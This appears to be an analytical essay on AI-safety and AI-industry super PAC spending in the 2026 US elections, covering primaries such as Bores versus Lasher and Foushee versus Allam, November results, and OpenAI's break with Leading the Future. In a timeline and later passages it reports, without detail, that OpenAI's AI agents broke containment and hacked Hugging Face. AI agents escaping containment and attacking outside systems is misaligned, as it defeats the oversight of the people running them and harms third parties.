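Eric Neyman estimated that advertising in the Bores race cost $290 to $700 per vote gained. At that rate, that $1 million would have gained De La Cruz roughly 1,400 to 3,500 votes, fewer than his margin of 4,990. Ads may well be cheaper and more effective in San Antonio than in Manhattan, so the money could have been decisive. But its effect is hard to separate from that of Trump's endorsement. The committee's ads promoted the endorsement and did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and Texas Public Radio's *Trump-backed Carlos De La Cruz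 wins GOP runoff* (2026) counted the result among a series of wins for candidates Trump had endorsed.

The Democratic arm's candidate in Texas, former representative Colin Allred, challenged Representative Julie Johnson in a newly drawn Dallas district. Allred wanted a federal AI framework that left state laws in place, which was closer to the network's position than Mealer's view was. Johnson also wanted Congress to regulate AI, so voters weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of safeguards. Allred's website had a chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude, that answered questions in the character of his six-month-old puppy. Johnson said the chatbot was spreading misinformation about Allred's record.

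Allred won by 53.9% to 46.1%, according to Audacy's *Colin Allred defeats Julie Johnson in Democratic runoff for Texas 33rd District*. He had outspent Johnson over the whole race and had led her by more in March. The network's $400,000 may have helped him keep his lead, but it probably wasn't the reason he won. Allred won the seat in November, while De La Cruz and Mealer lost.

### Valerie Foushee and Nida Allam

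North Carolina's 4th district, which includes Durham and Chapel Hill, provides the best evidence that the network's money may have decided a primary. The district is safely Democratic, so the March 3 primary effectively chose its representative. Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, was running against Foushee for the second time. Foushee won their 2022 primary by a much larger margin, after the pro-Israel group AIPAC spent heavily for her.

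Allam raised nearly $300,000 more than Foushee, according to OPB's *4 charts show where money is going in the midterms* (2026). She also had far more outside support until late February. The American Prospect reported that American Priorities, a super PAC formed to counter pro-Israel spending, had put in $550,000, and other progressive groups nearly $500,000.

Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic committee, then reported $1.6 million in spending for Foushee between February 19 and February 23. The largest entry, for about $1 million, came eight days before the vote. Some accounts give the total as $1.3 million, probably because of a clerical error. Transformer's North Carolina page once listed $338,000 of the pro-Foushee money under the 6th district, which left $1.27 million under the 4th.

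The ads left out AI and presented Foushee as an opponent of Trump and of ICE, Andrabi writes.

Unofficial results gave Foushee 49.18% and Allam 48.22%, according to the Carolina Journal. The margin was about 1,200 votes, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. Allam could have asked for a recount but conceded the next day.

The network's spending therefore decided the race if every $1,350 of it added at least one vote to Foushee's lead. This seems quite likely, since $1,350 is about twice the upper end of Neyman's estimate of the cost of a vote. Allam's allies eventually spent nearly $2 million, according to Fox News' *Nida Allam launches Democratic primary challenge against Rep. Valerie Foushee*. Foushee's other main outside supporter, Article One PAC, spent $600,000. Without the network, Allam would have had about three times as much outside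 money behind her as Foushee.

The voting pattern fits this explanation less well. Foushee did best among people who voted early or by mail, some of whom had probably voted before most of the ads appeared, while Allam surged among those who voted in person in Wake County. The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026) notes that a company had proposed a data center there, near Apex. Allam campaigned against it. Foushee didn't support it either, but said local leaders should decide. Early voters are often older and more loyal to incumbents, so this pattern doesn't rule out an effect from the ads.

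The late spending also gave Allam something to campaign against. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on the weekend before the primary, and the US military reportedly used Claude in the operation. In her last ad, released the day before the vote, Allam connected the attack to the super PAC supporting Foushee. After losing, she wrote that "the AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress."

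The phrase spread well beyond her supporters, although the super PAC belonged to a network that wants more AI regulation. The Intercept described Foushee's backers as "pro-AI groups." Voters who dislike AI companies may not care much whether a super PAC is linked to Anthropic or to OpenAI's president. But Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, told NOTUS that AI money was unlikely to become as toxic among Democrats as AIPAC's.

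Foushee promised in her victory statement to regulate AI and to overturn *Citizens United*. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and her win preserved the network's relationship with her. Allam also wanted to restrain the industry, so the seat would have gone to a supporter of regulation either way. The network's spending against Allam also made enemies of progressive groups that might otherwise have supported some of its platform.

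### Bores against Lasher

New York's 12th district was a much better test, because both networks spent millions there and Bores was not a safe choice. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). On June 23, Bores finished second of five candidates. State assemblyman Micah Lasher won with 39%, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came a distant third.

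Safety-side groups spent about $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Citation Needed put the Public First network's share of the $19 million at $13.2 million, and Transformer put it at $15.0 million. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* gave a lower figure of roughly $12 million in the week of the primary, before all the reports were in.

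The network's share of the $19 million that Rogelberg reports was probably between $13 million and $15 million, and the allies' spending fits the higher figure slightly better. You Can Push Back had spent at least $1.9 million, and Dream NYC at least $1.67 million. Adding those to Transformer's figure gives $18.6 million, close to Rogelberg's total. Adding them to Citation Needed's figure gives only $16.8 million, so the allies would have needed to spend about $2 million more than those minimums. That is possible, because both minimums date from before the final days.

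More than two-thirds of the safety side's money arrived in roughly the last three weeks of the campaign, after voters had already been seeing ads about Bores for six months. In early June, Transformer reported $5.5 million supporting Bores: $3 million from the network, $1.9 million from You Can Push Back and $580,000 from Dream NYC. Leading the Future had spent $4.2 million by then.

At that stage extra money probably did little. In the invented House primary, where each additional $1 million gained half as many votes as the one before, spending $19 million would gain only about 30 more votes than spending $8 million. Real returns may not shrink that fast, but a two-to-one advantage at this level of spending matters much less than the ratio suggests.

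The advantage was also smaller than those totals suggest. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that made $18 million working against Bores, almost as much as the $19 million supporting him. Lasher had been the favorite and won, which fits Daniel Eth's prediction that heavy spending on both sides would mostly cancel out and leave other factors to decide the race.

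The result was not a vote on AI safety either. New Yorkers who cared about AI had two acceptable candidates, because Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and later promised much the same agenda in Congress. He also supported a moratorium on building data centers, which Bores did not. Most voters were probably thinking about other issues. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling firm, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

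### Who gained from the New York race?

Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for the wider AI safety lobby. He told Politico that the race had shown how much money the movement could raise, and he credited pressure from his network for OpenAI's recent efforts to distance itself from Leading the Future. He said he would welcome another fight like it because this one had made voters more aware of AI safety.

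Kovacevich, whose group represents technology companies, dismissed this account, saying, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He told Rogelberg that the network had wanted to claim credit for electing a prominent champion of AI regulation. That seems right, since the network would hardly have spent $15 million on a House primary just to show that it could raise the money. Carson, who called the loss a tactical victory, would surely have said the same of a win.

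Some evidence supports Carson. Leading the Future had promised to make an example of Bores, yet its election-night statement didn't mention his name. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign of this kind. Calvin argued that the backlash against its ads had lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Calvin wants stricter regulation and so has a reason to see it that way, but if the attacks had worked, Bores would probably not have risen from single digits to a close second. Some of that rise must also have come from the $19 million spent supporting him.

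It is even less clear what the industry got for its money. Leading the Future opposed Bores and spent $8 million helping to elect Lasher, who agreed with Bores on safety rules but was tougher on data center construction. Lasher's position on data centers could harm the industry more than anything Bores proposed. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

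Rogelberg concluded that AI companies were "getting very little in return" for their spending across 35 elections. For the New York seat itself, that criticism applies to both sides. Bores and Lasher differed little on policy, so the choice between them would have changed few votes in Congress. Neyman had estimated that having Bores in Congress might make it 2% better on AI. The gain over Lasher would have come only from Bores's greater expertise and interest in the subject, and was probably much less than 2%.

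Supporters of the spending can argue that the network was also protecting legislators elsewhere. That is a good reason to enter the race, but it doesn't justify every dollar spent there. By early June, Bores's supporters had already outspent Leading the Future, so legislators could see that he had support. Much of the later money might have done more for candidates in cheaper races.

The spending also lost the network some goodwill with Lasher, the winner. He can still vote for the safeguards it wants, but he owes it nothing, and he promised in his victory speech to keep his distance from both AI companies.

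The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He kept talking about the issue, attacked AI super PACs and what he called tech oligarch money, and won his state Senate primary on the same day as the New York primary, Axios reported. His win suggests that a Republican can campaign on AI safeguards, even against his own party's White House, and survive a primary. But it may not carry over to a contest like the one in Manhattan, because winning a state legislative race takes far fewer votes than winning a seat in Congress.

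## The November 2026 results and the two-party approach

The Public First network reportedly backed 17 congressional candidates in 2026, 10 of whom won. Most of its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans in close races lost. Public records identify 16 candidates it helped. The sums below come from Transformer's tracker as of December 1, except for Josh Gottheimer's.

| Candidate | Seat | Before the election | Network's spending | Result |
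|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York 12th | Safe Democratic | $15.0 million | Lost primary |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina 4th | Safe Democratic | $1.6 million | Not confirmed |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th | Competitive | $599,000, all against Gabe Evans | Won |
| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7th | Republican-held | $570,000 | Won |
| Colin Allred (D) | Texas 33rd | Safe Democratic | $400,000 | Won |
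| Josh Gottheimer (D) | New Jersey 5th | Safe Democratic | $300,000 in issue ads | Won |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th | Republican-held | $263,000 | Won |
| Scott Wiener (D) | California 11th | Safe Democratic | None by the super PACs | Won |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | Expected to favor Republicans | $1.6 million, including $740,000 against a primary rival | Lost |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th | Drawn to favor Republicans | $1.5 million | Lost |
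| Alex Mealer (R) | Texas 9th | Drawn to favor Republicans | $1.0 million, including $98,000 against a primary rival | Lost |
| Celeste Maloy (R) | Utah 3rd | Safe Republican | $1.0 million | Not confirmed |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | Competitive, redrawn to favor Republicans | $960,000 | Lost |
| Kevin Hern (R) | Oklahoma Senate | Safe Republican | $808,000 | Not confirmed |
| John Cowan (R) | Georgia 11th | Safe Republican | $759,000 | Not confirmed |
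| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Competitive | $263,000 | Won |

The four unconfirmed results are all in seats normally safe for the candidate's party. If all four candidates won, the list contains 11 wins and 5 losses. The reported tally differs from this, so either one of the four lost or the tally covers a slightly different set of candidates.

Bores is the only one of the network's candidates known to have lost a primary. CNBC reported in July that they had won every other race the network had entered, in an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Singer won his primary in August.

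Some of the wins are only loosely tied to the network. Gage counts Wiener among the network's Democrats, but its super PACs reported no spending on his race. Leading the Future also endorsed Gottheimer, so both networks can claim his win. In Colorado, the network paid for ads against Evans, the Republican incumbent, while Chris Larsen's group You Can Push Back had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the Democratic primary, according to White.

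### How much the Democratic wave explains

Democrats flipped more than 40 of the 220 House seats that Republicans had won in 2024. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might finish with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Franzen (2026) noted in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

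A swing of that size outweighs the effect of most advertising. If mapmakers draw a district to give a Republican a six-point win and the whole country moves eight points toward the Democrats, the Republican loses by two. A few hundred thousand dollars of ads from an AI group will rarely make up that difference.

That is roughly what happened to the four Republicans who lost. None was an incumbent, and all ran in districts that looked favorable when the campaign began. In Alabama, for example, Republicans had redrawn the 2nd district to their advantage, but the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, held it. The same swing helped Rutinel, Poindexter and Brooks, who all won Republican-held seats, so neither their wins nor the Republicans' losses are good evidence of how well the network's methods work.

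Only eight of the 16 races are useful for judging whether the network's ads worked in November. Bores never reached the general election, and seven other candidates ran in safe seats, where the November result was hardly in doubt.

In five of those eight (Brooks, Singer, De La Cruz, Marques and Ricketts), the network appears to have spent money only on the primary. In the other three, it spent about $599,000 against Evans in Colorado, $570,000 for Poindexter in Ohio and $268,000 for Mealer in Texas after the primaries. Together that is $1.4 million, or about 5% of what its super PACs spent on federal candidates.

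At Eric Neyman's $290 to $700 per vote, the network's ads would have gained 800 to 2,100 votes in each of the Colorado and Ohio races, and 400 to 900 in the Texas race. Those prices come from a primary, and general-election voters are probably harder to persuade, so these vote totals may be too high. The ads could have decided Colorado's 8th or Ohio's 7th only if the result was very close.

Ricketts is the network's best-known Republican success, but the network must have contributed very little to his win. His race against the independent Dan Osborn was unexpectedly hard, and Fairshake spent $13.5 million opposing Osborn, about 51 times what Public First had spent on Ricketts in the primary.

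The network's primary spending could still have affected who sits in Congress, but only where the nominee won the general election. Foushee's one-point primary win in a safe Democratic district remains the strongest case.

### Florida's 25th district

The race in Florida's 25th district is the only general election in which the two networks are known to have backed opposing candidates. Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Representative Jared Moskowitz, which is the reverse of what their reputations would suggest.

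The new district runs along the coast from Delray Beach to Miami Beach, and forecasters expected it to favor Republicans (Gillespie, 2026, *Democrat Rep. Jared Moskowitz wins newly created 25th district*). Singer, a former mayor of Boca Raton, beat several other Republicans for the nomination on August 18. Moskowitz defeated Oliver Larkin, a progressive, in the Democratic primary the same day (Gillespie, 2026, *Rep. Moskowitz fends off progressive challenger in FL-25 Democratic primary contest*).

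Moskowitz won in November by about 51.5% to 46.4%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish Democrat Jared Moskowitz wins Florida congressional seat*.

The two networks barely competed in this race, though the result looks like a direct defeat for Public First. Public First seems to have spent all of its $1.6 million in the Republican primary and none on ads against Moskowitz. Leading the Future probably didn't spend much either. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found in late October that only one Democrat, Ritchie Torres of New York, had received more than $1 million from industry-friendly AI groups, so Moskowitz must have received no more than that.

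A larger campaign for Singer probably wouldn't have worked either. If 300,000 people voted, Moskowitz's lead was about 15,300 votes. Gaining that many votes would have cost between $4.4 million and $10.7 million at Neyman's prices. The network's Republican committee spent $7.9 million on all its candidates combined.

The race does show a drawback of helping to choose a party's nominee. Public First succeeded in the primary, assuming its ads helped, but ended up with no ally in the seat. Moskowitz will serve in the majority and has some reason to be grateful to Leading the Future, but not to Public First.

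### Leading the Future lost more of its close races

In the general election, Leading the Future most heavily backed Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, some of it in the primary runoff, according to Stan. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline."

The network's Republican arm also spent $590,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district, which Fox News had described in the spring as reliably Republican. Flint lost despite President Trump's endorsement. In North Carolina's 1st, the network spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican nomination. Redistricting had made the district more favorable to Trump, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), but the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept the seat.

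Gage writes that Leading the Future "lost every competitive general-election race it entered" and names these three. Gage omits two other candidates the network backed, Jay Feely in Arizona's 1st district and Jimmy Gomez in California's 34th, who both lost races that were still too close to call the next morning. Gage also overlooks Moskowitz, who won a district that was supposed to favor the other party. A fairer count is one win in six competitive races.

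Public First did better, winning four of its eight competitive races, but the difference between the networks' records reflects party more than skill. Together, the two networks backed candidates in 13 contests that were competitive or for seats Republicans had expected to win. In 11 of those, a Democrat faced a Republican, and the Democrat won every time. The other two were Nebraska, where Ricketts faced an independent, and California's 34th, where both candidates were Democrats.

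Picking the Democrat in every race would have predicted all 11 results, and knowing which AI network supported whom would not have improved the prediction. The list is somewhat biased because it leaves out the safe Republican seats that didn't flip. Even so, a candidate's position on AI does not appear to have outweighed party in any of the 11 races.

Public First's Republicans probably didn't lose for lack of money, since other Republicans with better-funded backers also lost. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races, at a cost of $58.6 million, according to White. Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative pro-AI group outside Leading the Future, supported losing Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas.

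Leading the Future did better in safe seats, where it spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election. By July it had also backed 28 candidates, 25 of whom had already won their primaries, while Public First had entered only 11 races. The industry network may therefore have more allies in the new Congress despite its worse record in close contests.

Public First had planned to enter 50 to 60 races, but by December its super PACs had reported spending in only 14 federal ones. Counting state races and the nonprofit's issue ads would raise the total, though probably not to 50.

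### Why the network still needs Republicans

The argument for funding both parties starts with the votes a bill needs to become law. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and all 56 Democratic senators support an AI safety bill, it still needs four Republicans to reach 60 votes. President Trump can then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even at the top of Hashim's range, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override.

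The Democratic wave made passing a bill easier than when Democrats controlled neither chamber, but a bill still needed Republican votes. If one passed, Trump's Commerce Department would probably have to write the detailed rules and enforce them until January 2029. The department would be poorly suited to carrying out a law that Republicans saw as an attack on their party.

That doesn't mean a super PAC should buy ads for Republicans, since the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously before any of the safety networks existed. But senators only had to leave state laws alone. Voting for new federal requirements on a powerful industry is harder, and a Republican who does so may want to know that someone will help in the next primary.

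Trump's position also limits what the network's spending can achieve. Many Republicans will vote for a safety bill without Public First's help if he supports it, and few will defy him over $1 million in ads if he strongly opposes it. Friendly Republicans matter most when the White House is undecided or willing to bargain, because they can help write a version it will accept. That goal is narrower than building a general Republican majority for AI safety, and it calls for a few committed members more than for many mildly sympathetic ones.

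### What the losing Republicans cost

Gage concludes that the bet on Republicans "did not pay off this year." The spending figures support this. About $5.1 million of the Republican committee's $7.9 million went toward electing Singer, De La Cruz, Marques and Mealer, including attacks on their primary rivals. Another $2.6 million went toward Maloy, Hern and Cowan, whose November results are not confirmed. Spending on Ricketts, the one confirmed winner, made up 3% of the total.

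The committee was also a larger part of the network's strategy than the totals suggest. The network spent so much on Bores that it appears to favor Democrats heavily. Outside his race, it spent $7.9 million trying to elect Republicans and $3.5 million trying to elect Democrats, according to Transformer's figures for the Democratic committee.

Judging these choices only by the results would be unfair, since almost nobody predicted a Democratic victory on this scale. But the president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm, and newly drawn districts with no incumbent are among the easiest to lose. The network could have allowed for that when it chose where to spend. This criticism applies more to Singer, whose primary was in August, than to the Texans, whom the network began supporting in February.

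The main reply is that the network wants lasting relationships, so one bad election doesn't prove that the two-party approach failed. A Republican it helped in 2026 may remember that help in 2029, and other Republicans can see that the network helps those who support safeguards. Carson's comment after the election, "We showed our might," fits this view because it is about the network's reputation, not its win rate.

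The reply works better for some candidates than for others. Protecting a legislator who has already taken a risk for AI safety sends a message to other legislators, even if that legislator loses. The network could make that argument about Bores. But the four losing Republicans weren't members of Congress punished for their votes on AI, and the industry network is not known to have spent against any of them. The ads for them were mostly an investment in gaining allies in the next Congress, and most of that investment is lost when the candidate loses, unless the candidate runs again or influences the party in some other job.

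Public First's spending on losing candidates also hurt its standing among Democrats. Four Democrats who will vote on AI bills in the House in 2027 won seats that Public First had tried to fill with Republicans. Most probably don't hold a grudge, since nearly all the money went into Republican primaries. The exception may be the Democrat in Texas's 9th district, because the network kept supporting Mealer after the runoff.

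Republicans may not notice how much the network helped them. Rouhandeh found that groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Public First paid for only about $1.4 million of its side's attacks. Most of the rest came from Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which took nearly the opposite approach and benefited from the same wave. A Republican who remembers being attacked by "AI safety groups" has little reason to distinguish between the committees, which makes it harder for Public First to work with the party.

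### Which Republicans were worth supporting?

The results are a better argument for choosing Republicans more carefully than for abandoning them. One more House Democrat changes little if the party already has a large majority there, while a Republican senator who supplied one of the four missing votes could matter much more. If the network had moved its whole $7.9 million to Democrats, it might have helped them win another seat or two, but it would still have had no way to get legislation past the Senate or the president.

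Safe districts suit the network better than marginal ones, because the primary usually settles them and the winner can expect to stay in office for years. Maloy, Hern and Cowan fit this description, while the four who lost ran in districts that only looked safe. The wave strengthens the case for safe districts, because the Republicans who remain in the House mostly come from safer districts and have more to fear from a primary than from a Democrat.

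This approach could also leave the network with a long list of winners who promised it nothing, because entering a safe Republican race costs little and inflates a group's win rate. Mealer's public position on preemption was already closer to Leading the Future's than to the network's. A relationship with a member is useful only if that member will eventually cast a vote that the industry or the White House dislikes.

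Public First's $15 million project to praise Republican officeholders may have been a better use of money because it featured people who had already taken a public position on AI and didn't depend on winning close races. But ads praising an official who faces no immediate threat may not earn much loyalty.

Ricketts will be the clearest test of the relationship argument. He worked on chip controls before the network supported him, and his new term runs until January 2033, so he will probably vote on AI bills under at least two presidents. But Fairshake, which Andreessen Horowitz helps fund, gave him much more support than the network did. If he votes for binding safety rules over Andreessen Horowitz's objections, Public First's $263,000 will seem well spent, though he might have voted the same way without it.

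## Whether the spending changed companies, candidates and Congress

Brad Carson's broadest claim for the Public First network is that it changed how companies and politicians behave, regardless of who won, starting with OpenAI, which spent the summer of 2026 distancing itself from Leading the Future. Much of this behavior did change, but it is harder to show that super PACs caused the change, because a serious AI security incident, a revolt against data centers and a Democratic landslide happened in the same months.

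### OpenAI and Leading the Future

OpenAI had been closer to the industry network than its donor list suggests. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, advised on setting the network up. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, people in AI policy circles believe Lehane also picked Josh Vlasto to help run it, and neither organization denied this when asked. In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, told Transformer that four entities funded his work and "OpenAI is just one of them." But Leading the Future and OpenAI both say the company has never given the network money.

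On June 1 OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that no outside political group represented the company's views and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. OpenAI also asked advocacy groups not to use astroturfing, or fake grassroots support. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

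OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also stopped giving. Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would donate $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026. They never gave the second half, according to New York Times reporting recounted in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that the couple did not plan to give more. They did not take back the $25 million already given.

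| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 31 | The quarter in which the Brockmans' second $25 million was due ends without it |
| May | OpenAI employees press Lehane to clarify the company's ties to the network |
| June 1 | OpenAI publishes its statement |
| Early June | Public First's spending on Alex Bores reaches $3 million, a fifth of its eventual total |
| About June 11 | Brockman tells staff there are no plans to give more |
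| June 18 | Guardrails Alliance launches |
| June 23 | Bores loses |
| July | OpenAI admits that its AI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| September 9 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |
| September 30 | The New York Times reports Brockman's decision |
| October 5 | Politico publishes Sam Altman's remark that AI money in politics isn't working |

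After the New York primary, Carson told Politico that pressure from his network's super PACs had led OpenAI to step back. The timing gives little support to this claim, because most of the network's money for Bores arrived after OpenAI's statement, and the Brockmans' payment was already two months late by then. Guardrails Alliance attributes Brockman's decision to pressure from inside and outside the company. But the group launched a week after Brockman told the staff, though its founders may have been organizing earlier.

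Pressure from OpenAI's employees is a better explanation. They confronted Lehane at a tense meeting shortly before the company issued its statement, and Brockman described their discomfort in his message as a problem to solve. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, credits the employees. One researcher was glad to have something to show congressional staff, which suggests that people in Washington had also been asking about the connection.

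Public First may have contributed indirectly. The employees objected to Leading the Future's tactics, and its attacks on Bores would probably have received less coverage if nobody had fought back. More internal messages from April and May could show how much this mattered. Carson has a good case if they show that executives were worried about Public First's ads or budget. If executives discussed only their own staff and the press, most of the credit belongs to the employees and to Leading the Future's choice of target.

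The missing $25 million would have increased the industry network's receipts by about a third. But the network finished the year with more than $20 million unspent, so it probably didn't cancel any ads for lack of money. Brockman's withdrawal will matter more if it discourages other donors before 2028.

### What else changed OpenAI's policies?

OpenAI's positions on regulation changed too. In the spring it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees complained, it withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill. In September, Lehane promised that OpenAI would work with Congress on mandatory safety rules and keep supporting state legislation in the meantime (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Lehane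 also told reporters OpenAI was backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits.

The Hugging Face hack is the obvious alternative to the spending as an explanation for the September announcements, but it can't explain the reversal in Illinois, which happened before the hack. By June the White House was also taking more interest in regulating frontier models, so a company that expected new rules had good reason to help write them.

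Google DeepMind had no known ties to Leading the Future, and so no reputational damage from it to repair, but it still joined OpenAI and Anthropic in several weeks of joint safety work that fall. This suggests that the incident and the changing politics of AI would have shifted OpenAI's position somewhat even without the super PAC fight.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further than the June statement by criticizing the whole industry's political spending. The title of ИноСМИ's Russian translation of the Politico interview, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), includes the phrase "it's clearly not working." Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated the remark as an admission of failure. Altman can't have been judging by win rates, since Bores had lost and nearly all of Leading the Future's candidates had won their primaries. He was more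 likely thinking of the industry's reputation. His company had also spent four months trying to distance itself from this spending, so the remark is weak evidence about whether the ads changed votes.

### Does the crypto playbook fail for AI?

The day before the New York primary, Kelsey Piper argued that Leading the Future had copied the method of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and that the method couldn't work for AI. Piper wrote that Fairshake succeeded because most voters pay no attention to crypto, so a politician who opposed the industry could expect attack ads and little reward. Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI, Piper argued, and will probably care more as it spreads through the economy, so an attack by the AI industry can help its target. Piper called Leading the Future, which is funded by many of the people building AI, "a bet against AI's own importance"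 because its method depends on voters not caring about the issue.

Piper's argument fits Bores's rise in the polls, though the ads supporting him also helped. It explains less about November, when the crypto industry's strategy failed for crypto too, even though hardly anyone thinks voters were angry about crypto. The Democratic wave is enough to explain both industries' losses. A year without a large swing would test the argument better. If candidates backed by crypto recover in 2028 and those backed by the AI industry do not, Piper's argument will look much stronger.

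Leading the Future acted as if it partly agreed with Piper. Two days after Bores lost, it announced $600,000 to support Jay Feely in an Arizona primary, and it is not known to have repeated the kind of attack it ran in New York. It had also endorsed New York's RAISE Act, and Build American AI had endorsed SB 315, though months earlier both groups had been campaigning for federal preemption of state AI laws.

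The network risked little with these endorsements, because both bills had already passed. Transformer noted that the endorsements followed a change in OpenAI's policy, while Andreessen Horowitz, the other main source of the network's money, had long argued against state AI laws. The network may simply have been trying to please two donors who no longer agreed. It also kept spending on candidates opposed to strict regulation. Support for a strong bill before it passed would be better evidence that Leading the Future had changed its mind.

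It spent cautiously in the fall. By October 26 it had put $7.4 million into general-election races while reporting $34 million in cash, according to Intercept figures that Bot Mutiny summarizes. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Dayen (2026) likewise argued in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that the industry's tycoons were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than help them.

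A more ordinary explanation is that spending on safe seats is a cheap way to make friends in Congress, and that the network wanted to save money for 2028. But Andreessen Horowitz also helps fund Fairshake, which spent tens of millions of dollars on close Senate races in the same election. The firm was evidently willing to fund contested races, which makes worry about AI's unpopularity a more plausible explanation. However, Leading the Future also spent heavily on Darline Graham in South Carolina and backed candidates who openly supported data centers, which doesn't fit well with trying to keep a low profile. The network's own tests of its ads would show whether naming an AI donor lost a candidate votes.

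### What candidates were willing to say

Candidates were far more willing to criticize technology companies than to discuss how to regulate advanced AI. The Tech Oversight Project found ads on what it calls tech accountability in 100 House races, 17 Senate races and 19 races for governor. The ads appeared in every toss-up race for governor and 86% of toss-up Senate races. By its count, Democrats and their allies ran two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

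The group wants politicians to run on this subject, and it searched for broad terms, including "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online." The published list doesn't include "artificial intelligence." Most of the ads tied technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption. In Alaska, Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola said residents' bills were rising because of data centers. In Nebraska, an ad attacked Pete Ricketts, whom Public First had supported, over tax breaks for Meta.

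A smaller number of candidates campaigned on AI policy. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan with support from Guardrails Alliance, called AI the most important issue of the election. He proposed a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). El-Sayed won, as did Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's comprehensive AI law, and Scott Wiener, the author of California's transparency law. Rutinel and Wiener had taken up the issue before either network existed, so the money may have helped them but can't be the reason for their views.

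The industry's spending also became a campaign issue. In September about 100 Democratic campaign staffers asked party leaders to reject Leading the Future's help, Yildirim reports, and some Republican candidates broke with President Trump to call for stricter safeguards. Yet Democratic strategists were still advising candidates that month to avoid the subject of AI regulation. Curi found that the two networks had also spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on ads that largely avoided AI.

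Candidates may have seen data centers and Big Tech as safe targets but still considered frontier AI rules risky, which would explain these facts. If so, the industry's threat had weakened but not disappeared, and Public First's promise of protection had not reassured everyone.

Rising electricity bills may explain the ads on data centers even if super PAC spending had no effect. AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats, by Molly White's count. Tech Oversight Project found the ads it counted in 117 House and Senate races, so at least 49 of those had no AI super PAC spending. Candidates in those races could still have read about the fight in New York. To separate the two explanations, researchers could date each candidate's first ad about AI and compare similar districts with and without super PAC money.

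### How much did the super PACs raise voters' interest?

Bores said the spending on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny. That is probably true in Manhattan, where both sides advertised for months and the race received national coverage, but it is much less clear for the country as a whole.

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor, but they could also call many other issues major. Pollsters didn't ask which policy voters wanted, so the 56% includes anyone who voted for a candidate because a data center would bring jobs. Hashim concluded in a post-election analysis for Transformer that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

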